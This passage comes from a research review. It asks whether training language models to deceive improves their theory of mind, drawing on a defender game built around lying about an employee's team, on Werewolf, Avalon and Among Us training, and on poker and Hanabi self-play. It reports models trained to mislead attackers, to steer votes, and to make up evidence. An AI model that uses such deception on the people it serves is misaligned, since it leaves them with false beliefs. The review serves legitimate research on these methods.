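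However, the evidence is weaker than in the main experiment. The percentages are consistent with a single run of 150 conversations for each model. Chance would produce a gap as large as that between 29.3% and 39.3% roughly one time in fifteen, without accounting for differences between training runs. The higher figure is also only three points above what a model would score by writing nothing. The untrained model scored well below that level, so it must often have credited attackers with knowledge they did not have. The reward for fooling attackers may mainly have taught it to stop doing this. That would still be an improvement, but a smaller one than learning to recognise what an informed attacker knows.

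The other favourable result comes from attackers not used in training. The cross-examiner asks about the same fact from several angles. The deception-aware attacker has a list of tricks that defenders use, and the bluffing attacker has the same list but also claims to have information it lacks. The table gives the belief accuracy of models trained only against the original attacker.

| Attacker | Untrained | Fooling reward | Belief reward | Both rewards |
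|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 49.0% | 53.3% | 58.7% |
| Cross-examiner | 40.7% | 56.0% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
| Deception-aware | 40.7% | 52.7% | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| Bluffing | 22.7% | 34.7% | 32.7% | 28.7% |

The model trained with the fooling reward did at least as well as the one trained with the belief reward against all three new attackers, though the difference exceeded two points only for the cross-examiner. It had a larger advantage in deceiving the other two attackers. On hard scenarios, it fooled the deception-aware attacker 40.6% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the belief-reward model, and the bluffing attacker 45.8% of the time, compared with 39.6%. The two models fooled the cross-examiner about equally often.

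So the gain persisted against different attackers, and a model rewarded only for lying kept at least as much of it as one rewarded for accurate beliefs. But this transfer is narrow, because all four attackers are the same language model with different instructions, and they ask the same kind of question about the same kind of chart. Some models probably also met a test company in training, with an attacker that knew a different amount about it. The test had 27 uninformed attackers, but it would have had 25 if the researchers had kept the three versions of each company together when they divided the scenarios.

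### Asking or inferring

Conversations grew from 3.1 turns to 4.0 with the fooling reward and 4.7 with the belief reward. The models may have used the extra turns to ask questions. The attacker's instructions allow it to reveal a piece of what it knows if the defender simply asks while trust is high.

In one conversation about an employee called Chloe, the defender asked what the attacker already knew about her role. The attacker replied that it had heard she was in the Quantum Systems division. The defender put this in its notes, invented a department and team within that division, and won. Its estimate of the attacker's knowledge was perfect because it had recorded the attacker's own answer.

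Asking is sensible, and Xiao and colleagues argue that an agent with real theory of mind should seek the information it lacks. The untrained model often lied straight away despite instructions to ask, so training changed its behaviour in a useful way. But a model can learn the single rule "ask before you lie" without getting better at inferring beliefs from what people say and do, which most people would expect improved theory of mind to include.

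When the researchers trained a model on the belief reward for 50% longer than usual, it ended up only asking questions. Its belief accuracy was 50.7%, well above the untrained model's, but it fooled only 26.0% of attackers, ten percentage points fewer than the untrained model did.

Even at normal length, training seems to have made Qwen worse at fooling attackers that knew nothing. By our calculation from the published rates, the untrained model fooled them about 77% of the time, the model with the fooling reward 69%, and the model with the belief reward 49%. The best move against an uninformed attacker is to lie at once, because each needless question makes the attacker trust the defender less. One uninformed attacker declared that it had detected the defender after being asked for its own opinion five times in a row. Ministral's success against uninformed attackers rose with training, so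 the decline is not inevitable.

Longer conversations cannot explain all of the results. Ministral had higher belief accuracy with the belief reward than with the fooling reward, even though it took slightly fewer turns. A version of Qwen trained with both rewards against the bluffing attacker scored 50.0% against the original attacker in an average of 3.5 turns. But conversation length is a poor measure of how much the defender learned by asking questions, because one well-timed question takes only one turn.

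The best example of inference in the paper is ambiguous. The attacker knew that Leo worked at SityCorp, one of three companies on the chart. The defender named the other two. When the attacker said that these didn't seem to match its information, the defender apologised and said that Leo worked at SityCorp, but gave the wrong division. The attacker accepted this. Xiao and colleagues describe this as a successful recovery, in which the defender used the attacker's reaction to work out what the attacker must know. They add that nothing in the prompt suggests this strategy.

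In its notes, however, the defender described the attacker as doubtful and planned to offer more options "while avoiding the true company", which was SityCorp. The defender may have understood more than it wrote, or it may simply have named the only company left.

A better way to separate asking from inferring would be to give the trained and untrained models identical transcripts, cut off at the same point, and have each model say what the attacker knew at the start. Neither model could then gain an advantage by asking questions, so if the trained model still did better, it would have improved at inference.

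Work on another game gives some reason to doubt that deception training would improve theory of mind. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) had language models play repeated rounds of hide-and-seek against programs with known rules for updating their beliefs. Imitation training improved the models' play in several settings, but their ability to predict their opponents and track beliefs remained limited. The researchers then trained a small Qwen model directly on the probabilities of its opponent's moves. Its predictions improved when it was given the opponent's type but got worse when it had to infer the type from earlier rounds.

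GPT-5.4 had a milder version of the same problem. It predicted and played better when the researchers supplied its opponent's correct beliefs, but asking it to describe those beliefs in more detail didn't consistently help it predict from the history of play. Like o3 in the persuasion game that Moore and colleagues designed, it was better at using someone's beliefs than at working them out.

### Lies that nobody can check

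Early in the project, the attacker and defender had no shared chart. Gemini 3 Pro and the older, cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash both fooled the attacker in 100% of conversations without any training, and the open-weight Qwen3-32B fooled it in 85.7%. The researchers added the chart because the game was too easy to be useful.

A lie fails only if it conflicts with something the listener knows. If the defender can invent a team with an unfamiliar name, the attacker has nothing to check it against. The chart gives the attacker something to check because every team belongs to one department and every department to one division, so naming a team also commits the defender to a specific department and division.

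Suppose the defender names one of the 26 wrong teams at random. If the attacker has no information about Diana's team, any answer fits. If its information places her in Operations, only eight of the wrong teams fit, and if it also places her in Support, only two do. The probability that a random lie fits the attacker's information therefore falls from 100% to 31% and then to 8%.

Even with the chart, careless lying works on an uninformed attacker. The researchers gave Qwen a simpler prompt that told it to answer falsely and confidently and did not mention what the attacker might know. The published figures imply that it fooled about 96% of the attackers that knew nothing. On hard scenarios it fooled 4.2%, probably because it tended to change every level of the answer, including the part the attacker already knew.

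If listeners cannot check what a model says, it can therefore deceive them very well without representing anyone's beliefs. Rewarding it for deceiving such listeners would mostly teach it to make things up confidently. The 13-point gain in belief accuracy comes from a task designed to prevent the model from succeeding this way, and there is no reason to expect the same gain from deception training in general.

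A model can often persuade people without first finding out what they know or value. When o3 could not see what its human targets knew or valued, it asked them only 0.4 times per game on average, yet they still chose its proposal in about half of the games. Moore and colleagues calculated that their rational program, given the same information the targets received, would have chosen o3's proposal in 2% of the games.

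When the attacker lies, a model can also get much better at deceiving informed attackers while barely improving at judging what they know. Xiao and colleagues trained one model with both rewards against the bluffing attacker, which claims knowledge it doesn't have. Against that attacker, the model's fooling rate on hard scenarios rose from 19.8% to 34.4%, but its belief accuracy rose only from 22.7% to 25.3%.

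The model that trained against the bluffer ended up with lower belief accuracy against all four attackers than the one that trained with the same rewards against the original attacker. This is some evidence against the argument that models learn most from guarded opponents. The researchers suggest that a harder attacker also makes learning harder. A model that almost never gets the belief reward has little to learn from, so beyond some level of difficulty, it may learn less from a more devious opponent.

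The stronger attacker model was not harder to fool. With the same instructions, GPT-5.4 fell for the untrained defender's lies 50.7% of the time, compared with 36.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. The information the attacker had and the behavior its instructions specified mattered more than its general ability.

### The missing honest defender

Every trained model in the study was prompted to mislead the attacker, even the models with the belief reward, which were not rewarded for lying. The comparison between the rewards therefore shows that a model can improve without a reward for deception, but not what would have happened without any deception. It included no equivalent of the honest and cooperative roles in the ideal experiment.

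The task could easily be adapted to reward helping the caller instead of fooling it. The caller could still have partial knowledge and be suspicious, but have a good reason to contact Diana. The defender would earn a reward if the caller left knowing the correct team and the defender had told it only what it didn't already know. To avoid repeating known facts, the defender would have to estimate what the caller knows, as it must now to fool the attacker.

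All the tests also use the same task. Xiao and colleagues did not give the trained models a standard theory-of-mind benchmark in the main experiments or the appendices. The experiment gives good evidence that deception training can improve belief accuracy within a task designed to require it, but we don't know whether a model that has learned to protect Diana would do any better on a false-belief story, a FANToM conversation or a game with a cooperative partner.

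The researchers take no position on whether language models should mislead others, and leave that decision to the companies that provide the models. They acknowledge that someone could reverse the roles and train a model to deceive the people it is supposed to serve. They also assume throughout that the caller is an attacker, and treat recognising one as a separate problem. A company would have to solve that problem before using such a defender, because a colleague who needs to send Diana a document would ask the same questions as an attacker.

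## Training models on Werewolf, Avalon and other hidden-role games

The Diana experiment had no honest player in the defender's position. Hidden-role games place honest and deceptive players under the same suspicion, so they could supply the missing comparison. Training on these games has made small language models much better at identifying which side each player is on. Most of that improvement came from rewarding models for judging other players correctly, and some models achieved it without practising lying.

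### Who has to lie and who has to notice

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know who the other werewolves are. The rest are villagers, most of whom know only their own role. Each night the werewolves kill someone, and each day everyone argues about who the werewolves are and votes on whom to exile. The villagers win if they exile every werewolf, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as villagers. One Night Werewolf has only one night and one vote. It adds the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes.

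In Avalon, a good majority faces an evil minority. The ordinary players are called Servants on the good side and Minions on the evil side. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil but has to be subtle about it. A leader proposes a team for a quest, everyone votes on the team, and its members then secretly choose whether to support or sabotage the quest. Evil wins if three quests fail. If three succeed, an evil player called the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and Good wins unless the guess is correct.

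| Role | Has to hide | Has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Villager, Servant | Nothing | Who is on the other side |
| Merlin | How much he knows | Whether the evil players suspect him |
| Werewolf, Minion | Which side they are on | Whom the others suspect and what they will believe |
| Assassin | Which side he is on | Which good player knows too much |

The deceivers already know who is on their side, but they have to work out what the other players suspect, which means reasoning about beliefs. A villager has to infer another player's role from that player's behaviour, and might do so without thinking about beliefs at all. In principle, then, the lying roles offer better practice in theory of mind.

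### Rewarding only wins

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first tried the most obvious reward, which was 1 if the trained player's side won and 0 if it lost. They trained one player per game, in whatever role it drew, while untrained models played the other roles.

Training did not reliably raise the reward. In Avalon, the reward rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only about 0.25 over the run. In Werewolf, it peaked near 0.88 and ended near 0.38. In One Night Werewolf, it ended about where it began. The reward was highest overall in Secret Hitler, a game of elections and policies, but its final value of 0.63 was barely above its average of 0.61.

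The Werewolf peak may be noise. The fractions 7/8 and 3/8 round to the reported 0.88 and 0.38, and the peaks and final values for the other games, except Avalon, are also close to eighths. This would happen if each point were the average of eight games. A player who wins half the time will win at least seven out of eight games about 3.5% of the time, so a run of a hundred training steps would contain three or four such peaks without any learning.

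Winning is a poor training signal for theory of mind because it depends on much more than how well a player reads the others. A villager who correctly accuses the werewolf can still lose if the others vote for someone else, and training on that result makes the correct accusation less likely.

### Rewarding correct guesses about roles

The researchers then had a model guess players' roles without playing, so it had nobody to persuade and no reason to lie. The model read part of a game's transcript, guessed which players were evil or which were werewolves, and was rewarded according to the guess's accuracy.

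| Model | Avalon, before and after | Werewolf, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Provisional | 0.29 → 0.38 |

Zhang and colleagues call DeepSeek-7B's Avalon curve a placeholder until a more stable run finishes, so the table leaves it out.

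Every model improved, but the Avalon scores should be compared with a baseline. In a standard game, 57% to 67% of the players are good, depending on how many people play. A model that called everyone good would score about that much, so a final score near 0.70 is only slightly better than no inference. The 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B is clearly better. In Werewolf, a model that called everyone innocent would score zero, because the score depends on naming the werewolves.

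The gains were largest late in the game. These are Qwen2.5-7B's scores at successive stages:

| | Avalon quest 1 | Quest 2 | Quest 3 | Werewolf day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| After training | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Before training, the model's guesses got worse as evidence accumulated, but after training it used the evidence. Four separate training runs on Werewolf all led to improvements, ranging from 15 to 36 percentage points.

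Some of the skill these games require has little to do with theory of mind. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five players, two of them evil. A team of Alice and Bob fails its quest, and so does a team of Carol and Dave. Each team must have included one of the two evil players, so Eve, the fifth player, is good. A player can work this out by counting, without considering what anyone is thinking. Two smaller versions of DeepSeek R1 got it wrong.

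Their own player, GRAIL, leaves most of the inference to a separate statistical model trained on the quests and votes, but not the conversation, from more than 100,000 games. A language model reads the chat and adjusts the statistical model's estimates slightly. GRAIL plays only on the good side, so it never practises deception, yet it won 67% of its games in a study with novice human players.

Werewolf has no quests, so Qwen2.5-7B's gains on the second and third days must come from what players said, how they voted and who died. That makes them better evidence than the Avalon gains that the model can read other players.

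### The Assassin who stopped talking

Zhang and colleagues compared honest and deceptive roles within Avalon. They went back to rewarding only wins, but kept the trained player in a single role throughout: Assassin, Merlin, Servant or Minion. Only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. Its replies also became much shorter. During the quests and discussions it did little more than agree with the others, and it made its real decision when guessing who Merlin was.

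The Assassin is on the lying side, but it improved while saying almost nothing. Its reward depended heavily on reading other players, because to find Merlin it has to infer from their actions which good player knows something a Servant would not. The Minion is on the same side and gets the same reward for winning, but it doesn't have to guess who Merlin is, and its results stayed noisy.

This suggests that the improvement came from learning to read other players rather than from learning to lie, but the evidence is not conclusive. The experiment measured wins, not how often the Assassin found Merlin. The untrained Merlins may also have been easy to identify from a crude cue, such as accusing the right people too early. And the Minion's failure may only mean that rewarding wins is a bad way to teach lying.

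### Learning to sway a vote

Models did learn to mislead when the reward was more specific. In One Night Werewolf, the researchers trained the Minion to pick an innocent player and draw the others' votes to that player and away from the werewolf. The rate at which votes went to the chosen player rose by 29% for DeepSeek-7B, whose side also won far more often, and by 12% for Qwen2.5-7B. It rose by only 2% to 6% for the other three models.

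In a second experiment, the other players in Avalon voted on a proposed team, read one message from the trained model, and voted again. The model was rewarded for moving the vote in a chosen direction. All five models improved, by 11% to 21%. Because the same players voted before and after the message, the shift can be attributed to what the model wrote.

The Minion experiment is deception training in the strict sense, but it did not test whether the Minion got better at judging what the other players believed. The voters were fixed models, so the Minion could have learned which phrases work on them without considering what they suspected. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive message might succeed through evidence, clarity, repetition, confidence or a weakness of one particular model. In all four repeated runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the Minion's messages got longer.

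Persuasion can backfire when a player suspects the wrong person. The researchers gave models playing on the good side in Werewolf no further training, but instructed them to write down their beliefs about hidden roles, to plan the effect of each message, or to do both. Planning alone cut Qwen3-4B's win rate from 21% to 12%. Writing down beliefs raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 34%. Across five models, the two instructions together raised the win rate by 3 to 13 percentage points. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) reports a larger effect from giving players explicit belief estimates, which raised the good side's win rate from 20.5% to 39.0% over 200 paired games. As in the inspection game, a fair comparison with a trained model would give the untrained model the same help.

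### Crewmates who learned to listen

In Among Us, crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while an impostor kills them one at a time. When someone reports a body, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to play the crewmates in a simplified version of the game, and rewarded listening and speaking separately.

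Between messages, a program asked each crewmate whom it would vote for. The listening part of training penalised a crewmate by

$$L=-\log p$$

where *p* is the probability it gave to the real impostor. Raising *p* from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the penalty from 1.39 to 0.69. The speaking reward was the change in the crewmates' combined belief:

$$r=B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}}$$

Here *B* is the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the real impostor. Suppose three crewmates give 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 after it. *B* rises from 0.9 to 1.5, so the speaker earns 0.6. As with Ruth's hints and bluffs, only the goal differs between crewmate and impostor. An impostor is trained on the same quantity with its sign reversed, so it gains by lowering those probabilities.

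Crewmates trained only to win ended up unable to identify the impostor and voted at random, even if they could identify it at the start. Adding the listening penalty greatly improved their win rate. Adding the speaking reward as well helped relatively little, because crewmates who had learned to listen were already sharing useful suspicions. Crewmates trained with both won twice as often as those trained only to win, and still won 51% to 56% of games after the impostors had trained against them.

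The trained crewmates often made up evidence against the real impostor, because they were rewarded for convincing the others, whether or not what they said was true. This pointed their teammates to the right culprit but gave them false beliefs about what had happened. It also makes the game a less clear comparison between an honest side and a deceptive one. The listening result isn't affected, because training in listening improved the crewmates without requiring them to say anything.

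Sarkar and colleagues also found that a team can win without any inference. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out the only player who spoke, the impostor. This strategy won nearly every game at first. To prevent it, the researchers stopped one crewmate from learning, so that the others had to play with someone who did not share their habits.

### Training a whole side at once

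Finally, Zhang and colleagues trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them for reading other players and for influencing them, but not directly for winning. The trained side's win rate still rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from about 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon.

The reading score in six-player Werewolf rose from about 0.05 to 0.70, but this gain exaggerates what the model learned about people. If two of the other five players are werewolves, naming two at random scores 0.40 on average. A score of 0.05 suggests that the untrained model often failed to give a usable answer, and the training penalised badly formatted answers.

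The win rates may also reflect habits shared between copies of a model, because one model played all the good players. Copies could recognise one another by a turn of phrase and vote against anyone who lacked it. The same setup led the crewmates in Among Us to vote out whoever spoke. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained good side won between 72% and 96% of games against nine different models playing the werewolves, but its scores for identifying hidden roles were more modest, from 0.52 to 0.64. Mixing in unfamiliar villagers would rule out a shared habit as the explanation for the wins.

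The trained model also did better in blind ratings of complete games, scoring 2.25 out of 5 for social reading, against 1.35 for the untrained model. A language model apparently supplied many of these ratings, although the paper describes the raters as invited human participants. The evidence is that the paper checks whether the result holds without the games in which Qwen3.7-Plus was both the opponent and the "scalable evaluator".

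### Winning without being believed

In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) built a benchmark, AmongUs-X, to examine whether models that win as impostors understand what the crewmates believe, which win rates alone may not show. The study involved no training. Twenty-one models played 8,718 games, and before and after each discussion a program asked every player how likely each of the others was to be an impostor.

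Deceptive efficacy is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of an impostor over a discussion:

$$\Delta S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(b_j^{\text{before}}-b_j^{\text{after}}\right)$$

where *b<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that crewmate *j* gives to that player being an impostor. A positive value means that the impostor came out of the discussion less suspected. This table shows how strongly each of eight measures correlated with a rating based on wins, in games between different models.

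| Measure | Crewmate rating | Impostor rating |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about who is an impostor | +0.81 | |
| Reducing the crewmates' suspicion | | +0.22 |
| Agreement within the side on whom to vote for | +0.83 | +0.50 |
| Staying alive while making progress | −0.44 | +0.47 |
| Truthfulness about where the player has been | +0.42 | +0.18 |
| Shift in the group's voting intentions | +0.39 | +0.01 |
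| Change in the player's own beliefs | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Overlap between teammates' alibis | −0.42 | −0.12 |

Good crewmates won largely by identifying the impostor and voting together. An impostor's wins were weak evidence of how well it lied, and the data are compatible with no relationship between winning and reducing suspicion. In self-play, every model left the crewmates more suspicious of the impostor on average. Impostors could still win by killing efficiently and surviving until time ran out.

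Crewmates won more than 90% of games against one impostor, but only 46% or 65% against two, depending on crew size. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found that the number of impostors largely determined who won in Among Us, while how much the players said hardly mattered.

Mirakhor overstates the results in concluding that impostors win without successfully deceiving anyone. Suspicion can rise during a discussion because someone saw the murder, and a skilled liar might keep it from rising further. Measuring that effect would require replaying the discussion with the impostor silent. The benchmark also makes lying unusually hard, since it checks claims about movements against the game's records and can alert listeners when it detects a lie. But it gives impostors a menu of cover stories, so choosing a lie takes less thought than in an ordinary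 game.

The thesis is inconsistent about games in which a model plays against itself. According to the text, impostors' wins were essentially unrelated to how well they limited suspicion, but a table gives a correlation of +0.65. A likely explanation for the higher figure is that when a model is bad at detecting impostors, its own impostor faces weak opponents, so it attracts less suspicion and wins more often even if its lies are no better.

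The accuracy figures also need a baseline. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.86, while a crewmate who knew only the number of impostors and suspected everyone equally would score about 0.80 at the start of a game, averaged over the four line-ups. The claim that the reported beliefs are well calibrated also has a problem. Good calibration would mean that about 70% of players given a 70% chance of being impostors are impostors. The supporting table puts the share of impostors among the players being judged at 2% to 6%, but the share must be at least about 17%, because each crewmate judges no more than six other players and at least one of them is an impostor.

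AmongUs-X asks impostors who the impostors are, which they already know, but not what the crewmates think. This omission is the biggest gap for theory of mind, because the program measures how a lie affects its listeners but not whether the liar anticipated those effects.

### When suspicion points the wrong way

Getting better at spotting werewolves might also not reflect better theory of mind. If werewolves hesitate or contradict themselves more than villagers do, a model can learn those cues and vote for whoever shows the most of them. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) tested this by adding a Jester, a third party who wins only if the others vote them out. The Jester wants to look like a werewolf, so exiling the most suspicious player may now let the Jester win.

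OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played every role. The villagers won all 11 games played without the Jester. When the Jester was added, they won 35% of games, the werewolves won 8% and the Jester won the rest. The werewolves know who their partner is, so any other player who seems suspicious must be either a villager or the Jester. Yet in 60% to 70% of the games in the main experiment, they helped vote the Jester out on the first day, which immediately lost them the game.

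Mittal treats the collapse in the villagers' performance when the Jester is added as a direct measure of missing theory of mind. Part of the drop may reflect a harder game, because even a perfect reasoner would struggle to tell a nervous werewolf from a Jester imitating one, and there are no human results to compare. But the villagers' perfect record without the Jester is consistent with players that vote for whoever seems suspicious without considering what anyone wants. Since ordinary Werewolf can reward that strategy, the models that Zhang and colleagues trained may have learned better cues rather than a better model of other players.

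The Jester also had a form of practice, in which a model wrote down lessons after each game for the next Jester to read, with no change to the model's weights. DeepSeek-V3.1's Jester won seven of ten games with the notes and three of ten without them. Its notes included advice to look suspicious without seeming to do so on purpose, which requires considering how other players interpret one's motives. This weakly suggests that practising deception can draw a model's attention to others' beliefs, but the samples are tiny and Mittal did not separately test the model's theory of mind.

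### Reading without lying

Language models can improve at social reading without practising deception. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B only as an Avalon investigator. Its training examples included what each player might believe and, for strong suspects, what that player wanted the investigator to believe. None included an evil player's reasoning or a plan to lie. The best version named exactly the two evil players in 18 of 25 new games, compared with 12 for the untrained model. Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18.

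The investigator's improvement was less convincing on 20 games between humans. Saad and colleagues scored each round with F1, which combines the share of accused players who are evil with the share of evil players accused:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{evil players accused}}{\text{players accused}+\text{evil players}}$$

Training raised this score from 0.43–0.46 to 0.53–0.60. But a model that accused all five candidates, two of whom are evil, would score 4/7, or 0.57. The trained models didn't necessarily do that, but the researchers say the gain came mainly from catching more of the evil players, which accusing more candidates would also achieve. By the end of the game, some trained versions named exactly the right pair less often than an untrained model did.

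The evidence from hidden-role games therefore suggests that models learn to infer who is on which side by reading other players, more than by lying to them. Role guessing, the listening penalty and the investigator's training all produced gains without rewarding lies, and the one role that improved reliably when rewarded only for winning has to make a guess at the end of the game. Lying may also teach models something, but researchers who trained models to lie in these games measured only votes and wins, not whether the models became better at judging what others believed.

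None of these studies tested a trained model outside hidden-role games either. Sarkar and colleagues changed the map and the number of tasks and players, and Zhang and colleagues changed the opponents. Saad and colleagues moved from generated games to human ones but stayed within Avalon, and they list transfer beyond the game as untested. Other researchers have trained models on several social games and tested them on unfamiliar ones, but they did not use the false-belief stories from ToMi, BigToM and FANToM.

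Researchers could make the missing comparison without a new game. They could give the same unfinished transcripts to the Minion that learned to steer votes, the model that learned to guess roles, and the untrained original of both. They could then ask each model who the werewolf is and whom each villager currently suspects. The second question has a definite answer because a program can query the villagers, as one did in Among Us. If practice at lying has a special benefit, the Minion should do best on the second question.

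## Poker compared with cooperative Hanabi and tic-tac-toe

Werewolf and Avalon can require a player to lie, persuade and read other people in a single conversation, so it is hard to tell which of these a model learned from. Simpler games separate these skills. Poker rewards misleading an opponent, the card game Hanabi rewards giving hints that a partner understands, and tic-tac-toe has no hidden information. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of one language model separately on each of these games, which is the closest self-play research has come to a controlled comparison of deceptive and cooperative practice. But it tested the copies on mathematics and general knowledge, where all three performed about equally well, and did not measure theory of mind.

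### A bluff with three cards

Kuhn poker is a tiny game in which bluffing still makes sense. The deck has a king, a queen and a jack, ranked from high to low. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card, and nobody sees the third. They then take turns to pass or bet one more chip. A player who passes after the other has bet gives up the pot. Betting in reply to a bet is known as calling. If both pass or both bet, the higher card wins.

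Suppose Ben goes first and passes, and Ruth holds the jack, the worst card. If she passes too, they compare cards and she loses her chip. If she bets and Ben gives up, she wins one chip, but if he calls, she loses two. When Ben calls with probability *c*, her bluff earns on average

$$1\times(1-c)-2\times c=1-3c$$

Passing earns −1, so bluffing is better whenever Ben calls less than two thirds of the time.

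How often she should bluff depends on what Ben does with the queen. Suppose Ruth always bets with the king and bets with the jack with probability *b*. If she never bluffs, a bet always means the king, so Ben should always give up, and then Ruth would do better by bluffing. If she bluffs with every jack, half of the bets Ben faces with a queen are bluffs, so he should always call, and then her bluffs lose two chips each. Ben has nothing to gain from either reply when calling costs him one chip on average, the same as giving up:

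$$\frac{b}{1+b}\times 2-\frac{1}{1+b}\times 2=-1\quad\Rightarrow\quad b=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

An optimal Ruth therefore bluffs with one jack in three.

That figure follows from the size of the bet and the pot. Ruth doesn't need to know anything about Ben, and a model could learn the frequency as a habit from wins and losses alone. Modelling Ben helps only if he plays badly. If he calls half the time, a bluff loses 0.5 chips on average, compared with 1 if she doesn't bluff, so Ruth should bluff with every jack. If he calls nine times in ten, a bluff loses 1.7 chips on average, so she should never bluff. To choose between these strategies, she has to learn how often he calls.

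### Hints about cards you can't see

Hanabi is a cooperative card game. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand but their own, and try to play the cards of each colour in ascending order. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a shared token to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The team loses a life when someone plays a card out of order. The full game has five colours, with cards numbered 1 to 5, and a top score of 25. Yuan and colleagues used Mini Hanabi, which has two colours, each with three 1s and one 2, and a top score of 4.

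A hint often conveys more than its literal content. Suppose the team has played a red 1, so the red 2 comes next. Ruth points out Ben's only red card. He can see another red 1 in Ruth's hand, so going by the literal hint alone, his card is equally likely to be the last red 1, which is useless, or the red 2. But Ruth can see his card, and each hint uses up a scarce token. If she would always give this hint about the 2 but only half the time about the 1, the chance that he holds the 2 rises to two in three. If she would never waste a token on the 1, he knows his card is the 2 and can play it.

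A cooperative game can require as much inference about intentions as a deceptive one. Hanabi players can't see their own cards, so they have to work out why a partner gave a particular hint. Poker players reason similarly when they judge whether an opponent's bet is a bluff.

Players can also do well at Hanabi without making such inferences. Two copies of a program that train together can settle on a code, such as "a colour hint means play that card", and follow it blindly. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* that earlier programs built for Hanabi scored about 24 out of 25 with copies of themselves but did much worse with unfamiliar partners.

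### What SPIRAL credits to poker

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. It included poker as practice in reasoning about probability. Training on poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight benchmarks, most of them mathematical, from 34.0% to 43.4%. Training on all three games raised it to 44.5%, while imitating a larger model's poker games raised it only to 37.4%.

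To find out why, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to check the model's reasoning for three patterns. Late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, expected-value calculations in 78% and 28%, and pattern recognition in 35% and 45%.

None of these requires a model to represent anyone's beliefs. In the expected-value example, a player with the jack who faces a bet can work out that calling loses two chips and folding loses one, whatever the opponent is thinking.

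Pattern recognition comes closest to modelling an opponent. In the published example, the player holds the jack and notes that its opponent won two earlier rounds with the king. It suggests that betting might exploit the opponent's "aggressive calling pattern". Although the researchers picked the example to illustrate a useful habit of thought, the player's conclusion is backwards, because a bluff only works against someone who doesn't call much.

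Liu and colleagues also tested their models on Truth and Deception, an unfamiliar game in which one player tries to make the other believe a false statement. These are the win rates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Model | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|
| Base model, no game training | 49.6% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 79.9% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 81.6% |
| Trained on negotiation | 82.8% |
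| Trained on all three | 84.0% |
| Instruction-tuned version, no game training | 75.5% |

The poker version did not do clearly better than the tic-tac-toe version, as would have been expected if practice in bluffing had taught the model something special about deception. When the three single-game models played Truth and Deception against one another, the poker version won the least often, at 45.4%.

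Most of the improvement probably came from learning to follow instructions. A base model has had no training in this, and the instruction-tuned version did nearly as well as the game-trained ones without playing any of the training games. In Pig, a simple dice game, every kind of game training raised the base model's win rate from 0.2% to at least 97.6%, so the base model must have been failing at something more basic than strategy, such as giving a valid move.

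### The same model trained on three games

Yuan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, which can already follow instructions and reason step by step. They trained one copy each on Kuhn poker, Mini Hanabi and tic-tac-toe, and a fourth on all three games, using the same algorithm and number of training steps. The reward was based on chips won in poker, cards played correctly in Hanabi (one point each), and winning or losing in tic-tac-toe.

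They then tested each copy on seven benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. Each copy answered the questions alone, in a cooperative system where copies checked each other's work, and in a debate where copies argued opposite sides before a judge.

| Training | Alone | Cooperative system | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 79.1% | 72.4% |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4% | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.1% | 81.5% | 73.7% |
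| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5% | 80.2% | 75.0% |
| All three | 62.8% | 82.2% | 76.0% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for cooperation. The debate scores fit that conclusion, but the cooperative scores do not, because they are the same for poker and Hanabi to two decimal places.

The differences are also too small to rank the games. Two of the seven benchmarks are mathematics competitions with only 30 and 40 questions, yet each counts for a seventh of the average. In the cooperative system, the Hanabi copy's lead over the tic-tac-toe copy comes entirely from four competition questions. The tic-tac-toe copy did slightly better on the other five benchmarks combined.

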